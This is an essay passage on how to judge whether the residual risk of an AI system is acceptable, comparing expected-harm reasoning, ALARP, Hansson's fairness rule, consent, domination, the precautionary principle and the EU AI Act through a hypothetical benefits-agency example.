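Expected harm is the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up across all outcomes and everyone affected. If all wrongful refusals are equally bad, B causes the least expected harm. An agency that chooses A accepts 50 more wrongful refusals a year, which is hard to defend to the people refused.

The rule works best for decisions that an organisation makes repeatedly. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) gives the example of a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Over so many accidents, chance variations largely cancel out, so making belts compulsory will almost certainly save lives. The agency is in a similar position. If the errors are independent of each other, A would wrongly refuse fewer people than B in less than one year in 200.

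The argument is weaker for rare disasters. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people has a lower expected number of deaths (0.05) than a 1 in 10 chance of killing one (0.1). But if the choice arises only once, the outcomes can't average out over many cases, and Hansson sees no compelling reason to prefer the option with fewer expected deaths.

He also objects that the calculation ignores who bears the harm, so a large enough gain to some people can justify any loss to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing 100 people to a 1% chance each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the rule requires the first. Many people would choose the second, because it doesn't single anyone out for near-certain death. Design B concentrates risk similarly, but much less severely.

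A defender of the rule can reply that a wrongful refusal harms some people more than others. People treated abroad may have fewer savings, or no relatives nearby to borrow from. If a wrongful refusal is about 45% worse for them than for other applicants, A and B cause equal harm, and if the difference is larger, A causes less. But if people treated abroad are as well off as other applicants, B causes less harm.

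### As low as reasonably practicable

The ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle comes from British safety law. An organisation must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost far more than the reduction is worth. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes it as a cost-benefit test weighted heavily towards reducing risk.

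An advantage of ALARP is that it requires the agency to look for improvements to the two designs. For instance, the agency could use B but send the 5,000 applications with foreign records to caseworkers, who would wrongly refuse 20 of them. B would make 30 mistakes among the other applicants, for a total of 50, a third as many as with B alone.

Suppose this mixed arrangement costs an extra €400,000 a year and prevents 100 wrongful refusals, which works out at €4,000 each. If economists value the harm of each refusal at €3,000, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the measure. Under ALARP, the agency would have to adopt it, because €4,000 isn't far out of proportion to €3,000.

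The result depends on the €3,000, and the organisation that would pay for a safeguard often supplies such figures. If caseworkers cost ten times as much, the agency could also keep B unchanged and still satisfy ALARP, leaving the group with a 2.4% risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive deals with this problem by adding an upper limit. It normally treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public as intolerable, whatever the benefits. The agency would need a similar limit for wrongful refusals, because ALARP alone doesn't provide one.

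### A fair share of the benefits

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions. He then looks for the conditions that would override this right by taking a simple rule and correcting its faults one at a time.

| When it is acceptable to expose a person to a risk | Hansson's reason for changing the rule |
|---|---|
| The benefits to anyone outweigh the risk | One person can suffer purely for the benefit of others |
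| The benefits to her outweigh the risk | She could stop strangers from driving in her town |
| As above, or she and others bear the same risk and she gains from the arrangement | It allows driving, but not exchanges of different risks, such as pollution from two factories whose neighbours use each other's products |
| The risk is part of a social system that works to her advantage | One class could do all the dangerous work and gain almost nothing |
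| The risk is part of an *equitable* social system that works to her advantage | This is his preliminary answer |

Design A passes the final version fairly easily because everyone's risk falls by the same amount. Design B fails unless people treated abroad gain enough to make up for their extra risk.

The mixed arrangement is a harder case. The group's risk stays at 0.4%, while everyone else's falls to 0.03%. If the software also shortens the queue for caseworkers, the group gains a little, which is enough for the fourth version of the rule but probably not for the fifth, because nearly all the improvement goes to other people. The agency could spend some of its savings on translating foreign records, so that the group's error rate falls too.

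Under Hansson's rule, the agency has to be able to explain to a particular applicant, whose records happen to be in Turkish, why it is acceptable to expose her to B's risks. Showing that B is worth its risks overall is no longer enough. Justifying a risk to the person exposed to it seems closer to how people argue about risk in ordinary life.

The rule is less clear about what a design should be compared with. Design A is better for everyone than caseworkers are. Compared with B, it wrongly refuses 110 fewer people in the group but 160 more of the other applicants, who could also ask for an explanation. Hansson accepts that his criterion needs further specification, which would mostly mean defining "equitable".

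The right Hansson starts from also faces an objection. Nearly everything people do exposes somebody to some risk, so a strict right against being exposed to risk would bring society to a halt. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers two solutions, which are to count only risks above a threshold, or to let other considerations override the right but require compensation when they do. It finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the right seems untenable until somebody can say how much risk is morally relevant. Without such a threshold, the agency might owe compensation to all 100,000 applicants, including those it correctly accepted. Hansson's rule avoids the paralysis but doesn't provide a threshold.

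### Consent

A patient's agreement makes it permissible for a surgeon to perform an operation that might kill her. An agency that needed the same agreement from every applicant would face the veto problem that van de Poel identified in experiments on a whole society. Hansson thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would create "a society of stalemates", in which one neighbour forbids the other to drive and the other forbids him to heat his house with coal. Keeping its caseworkers wouldn't solve the agency's problem, because an applicant could veto them too.

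Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they didn't know their own position in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two answers. John Harsanyi assumed that people would know their chances of ending up in each position and would choose the best average result. Someone with a 5% chance of belonging to the group treated abroad has a 0.15% risk of wrongful refusal under B and 0.2% under A, so she would choose B. John Rawls assumed that people wouldn't know these probabilities and would make the worst position as good as possible, so she would choose A, where nobody's risk exceeds 0.2%.

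Rawls was thinking about the basic structure of a society, not benefits software, but the example illustrates why hypothetical consent can't easily settle the matter. People who disagree about A and B will also disagree about what an imaginary applicant would accept.

Real consent is more useful where people can choose individually. The agency could let each applicant choose between B and a caseworker. If everyone treated abroad chose a caseworker and everyone else chose B, there would again be only 50 wrongful refusals. But applicants would have to know that B often misreads foreign records, and a caseworker would have to be a realistic option. If B takes a day and a caseworker takes four months, someone with no savings may choose B despite the risk.

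### Domination

In 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars, threw rocks at them and waved guns. They feared, among other things, that trials of a self-driving taxi service were making their streets unsafe. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, use this case to explore how one party can dominate another by exposing it to risk.

Douglas and colleagues apply the idea to AI by distinguishing the people who make decisions about a risk from those who benefit from it and those who are exposed to it. A passenger in a self-driving taxi depends on the company's decisions, but has chosen to ride and can hold the company to account. A pedestrian has no such choice and can do little except campaign for a ban. The company dominates her if it has power over her and can impose the risk more or less as it likes. Effective rules that limit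 what the company can do, and that both sides know about, end this domination.

Under B, the agency decides and 95,000 people benefit, but 5,000 bear most of the risk and can't take their applications to another agency. Applicants could also be dominated under A. If officials can change the software in secret and nobody can appeal, applicants depend on the officials' goodwill, even though their risk has halved. Published rules, written reasons and an independent tribunal would make them less dependent, even if the error rate stayed the same.

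This concern with power is valuable because tests based on error rates don't cover it, but it can't replace those tests. An agency could announce B's error rates in advance, follow all its published rules and hear every appeal, and still wrongly refuse 120 people from one small group.

### What the EU's AI Act means by acceptable

The AI Act requires the residual risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable but does not specify which of these tests to apply. Both A and B would probably be high-risk, because they determine who receives public benefits.

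Article 9 requires the risk from each hazard to be acceptable, so B's provider couldn't defend its handling of foreign records by pointing to an overall error rate of 0.15%. It would also have to make technically feasible changes to the design, such as having the software recognise foreign records and pass those applications to a caseworker. The European Commission's text requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, and to consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

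The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. If the agency hires too few people to hear appeals, that is probably outside the provider's duty.

The article doesn't specify a level of acceptable risk or who should judge it. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), written about the draft, suggests defining an acceptable risk as one that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". Under this definition, the judgement is at least not purely technical, but a society may be content for people treated abroad to wait longer and receive worse decisions. Hansson warns against confusing the risks that people *accept* with those that are *acceptable*.

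The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase taken from EU rules on medical devices. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that the medical rules define the phrase as reducing risk without worsening the balance of benefits and risks, and that the proposal left this definition out. In 2010, the Commission objected when an international standard for medical devices treated the phrase as equivalent to ALARP. The standard's European edition then ruled out economic considerations.

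The organisations that certify medical devices reported that they no longer knew where manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to put their economic calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that an impossibly strict rule encourages companies to hide their compromises. They prefer a standard of reasonableness that requires companies to explain their reasons, with guidance from regulators and input from the people affected.

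The final Act replaced "as far as possible" with "in as far as technically feasible", but it didn't adopt the European Parliament's proposal to judge residual risk by an explicit test of reasonableness. Some legal scholars think a provider may stop adding safeguards when the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. On that reading, B's provider could refuse to spend €4,000 to prevent €3,000 of harm. Others think the Act leaves less room for such calculations. Martin Ebers, for example, argues that it doesn't allow a provider to justify a system's risks by its usefulness. Technical standards are unlikely to settle the dispute, because the Commission asked for general standards, not limits on particular uses.

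Fraser and Bello y Villarino are right that the reasoning should be open. If the law lets B's provider consider cost, the people treated abroad should at least be able to read the calculation and challenge the €3,000 figure.

### When nobody knows the probability

The agency knows the error rates of both designs, but organisations often have to decide without such figures. A real harm can also be too small to detect. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 exposed people from 10% to 10.5%. It causes five additional cancers, but no study of those people could distinguish them from chance. He estimates that the smallest risks scientists can reliably detect are between 100 and 10,000 times larger than those most people would regard as minor.

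Finding no harm is therefore weak evidence that a risk is acceptable. If only 50 applicants had foreign records, B would wrongly refuse about one of them a year, and nobody would notice a pattern.

One response is the *precautionary principle*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle in international treaties and EU law applies only when there are good scientific reasons to suspect a danger to health or the environment, but not enough evidence to prove it. Authorities may then take protective measures, and often should.

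The argument for the principle is that some mistakes do more harm than others. Scientists demand strong evidence before they accept a new effect, because a false finding can mislead other researchers. An airline with reason to suspect an engine defect shouldn't wait for that level of proof before delaying a flight, because an unnecessary delay does much less harm than taking off with an engine that fails.

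Some people defend a stronger version, which forbids people from doing anything that could cause serious harm until they have shown it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that this version is paralysing, because inaction carries risks too. Under this version, the agency couldn't introduce B, which might be biased, or keep its caseworkers, who wrongly refuse 400 people a year. The legal version avoids the contradiction because it permits precautions without forbidding every risk. But somebody still has to decide which danger to guard against, and this is much harder when waiting causes more harm than a delayed flight does.

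### The cost of not deploying

Delaying an AI application can cause harm, as breast cancer screening shows. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (2026) compared radiologists who used AI with the usual reading by two radiologists. They report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and that the AI group did not have more false alarms.

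At those rates, the AI-supported method would find 805 cancers for every 1,000 women with cancer who attend screening, and the usual method would find 738. A health service that could use the AI but doesn't would miss 67 more cancers at screening. The women with those missed cancers would not appear in a database of AI incidents, because no AI system was involved in their screening.

The 67 missed cancers would lead to fewer than 67 deaths, because doctors would find many of them later, while they were still treatable, and some might never have caused illness. A fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings is a better sign that earlier detection helps. These cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

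Before the trial, a hospital had good reason to hesitate to use the AI, since it might have missed more cancers than a second radiologist. Trials and staged deployment can resolve the precautionary paradox when they can show in time whether the new system or the old service is riskier.

### The evidence dilemma

For many AI systems, it may become clear too late whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that AI develops quickly while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. A long study of a chatbot's effects on teenagers, for example, may describe a model that its developer has already replaced. Governments that act early may impose useless or harmful measures, but waiting for strong evidence may allow people to be hurt in the meantime.

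Governments could, however, take steps short of banning the chatbot, such as requiring its developer to keep records, report serious incidents and let independent researchers study its effects. If the danger turned out to be imaginary, these measures would have cost fairly little. A ban would need stronger evidence, unless the possible harm were so severe and irreversible that waiting for evidence made no sense.

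That exception covers some of the most disputed cases. People who think advanced AI could kill everyone don't expect a second chance, so they think early restrictions are justified even if they mean giving up large benefits, while people who doubt the danger see the same restrictions as a large and certain loss. A trial can't settle the disagreement, because this kind of catastrophe can't be tested on a small group first.

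### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, proposed a different approach in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distrust numerical estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no sound way to calculate them. They therefore look for policies that would help across many possible futures, above all policies that build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. They are wary of restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, since this concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

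The agency could pay a provisional benefit to anyone who appeals against a refusal. This would protect people treated abroad from B's known fault, and applicants more generally from undiscovered faults and mistakes by tired caseworkers. The agency doesn't need to estimate the probability of these errors to see that the measure would help, although it would sometimes pay people who weren't entitled to anything.

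Engineers have long worked in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how they use several barriers in a row, partly to protect against accidents that nobody has imagined. The barriers have to be independent. If three safety valves each fail one time in 1,000, the chance that all three fail together is one in a billion only if the failures are unrelated, and a fire could destroy all three at once. The agency's safeguards would not be independent if the official hearing appeals relied on B's summary of the medical records, because if B misread a record, the official would be misled too.

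Resilience helps much less against harm that nobody can recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually enough for institutions to adapt, so anyone who expects much faster change has reason to want prevention as well. Companies can also use resilience as an excuse. A company that releases a tool for making fake nude images shouldn't be able to answer complaints by recommending better counselling in schools.

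### Is minimising harm the right goal?

An agency that wanted only to minimise the harm done *by AI* would keep its caseworkers, even though 400 people a year would still lose benefits they were entitled to. Critics of minimisation complain that it neglects the good AI can do. A hospital that followed the same logic would miss cancers it could have found with AI.

One reply is to count the harms a system prevents as well as those it causes. This works for wrongful refusals and missed cancers, but less well for a program that teaches Portuguese, which may be worth a small risk to its users' privacy even though it prevents hardly any harm. Both ALARP and Hansson's rule allow for such benefits, so minimising harm need not mean ignoring them. But benefits to most people can then hide a serious harm to a few, as they do with design B.

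A second criticism is that minimisation treats some harms as negotiable when people should forbid them. A developer of a nudification app could halve the number of victims and claim to have reduced its risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares throwing a brick at somebody from a high building with throwing one down without checking whether anyone is below. The second person should have taken more care, whereas the first was trying to hit someone and should not have thrown the brick at all.

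Defenders can answer that the law should ban some practices before risk reduction begins, as the AI Act does. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes the Act's four categories of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Act bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk, which now include nudification, and requires risk management for those that pose a high risk.

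This is a good answer, although the two approaches overlap. The nudification ban requires developers of image generators to have adequate safeguards, so somebody must still decide how often a safeguard may fail. Knowing about a harm can also change how we judge it. Nobody designed B to hurt people treated abroad, but if the agency knows about the 120 wrongful refusals, has an affordable remedy and does nothing, it can no longer call them an accident.

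Finally, critics say that people who set out to minimise a system's harms rarely ask whether anyone needs the system. Perhaps half of the caseworkers' 400 wrongful refusals come from one confusing question on the application form. Rewriting that question would reduce them to 200, the same as design A, without any AI. An agency that compared only A and B would miss this option.

Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues against building an AI application at all if it would always do more harm than good, or if nobody has the means to make it ethical. It wants governments to assess proposed systems before development, perhaps through an independent body. The assessors would estimate the net benefit without counting on future technical breakthroughs. They would also check whether the organisation could monitor the system and answer for its effects, and whether a solution without AI could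 do the same job with less risk.

One reply is that existing methods, such as the NIST framework, already cover alternatives to AI, but this helps only if an organisation considers those alternatives early.

A more serious reply is that nobody can judge a system's benefits properly before it exists. A panel satisfied with two radiologists might have decided that breast screening didn't need AI. Lazar defends anticipation by arguing that people can identify what makes a harm more likely without predicting the whole outcome. That argument helps with the risks but much less with unexpected benefits.

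The case for making early assessment compulsory is strongest for public services that people can't avoid. The disability agency should have to show that it tried rewriting the form first.
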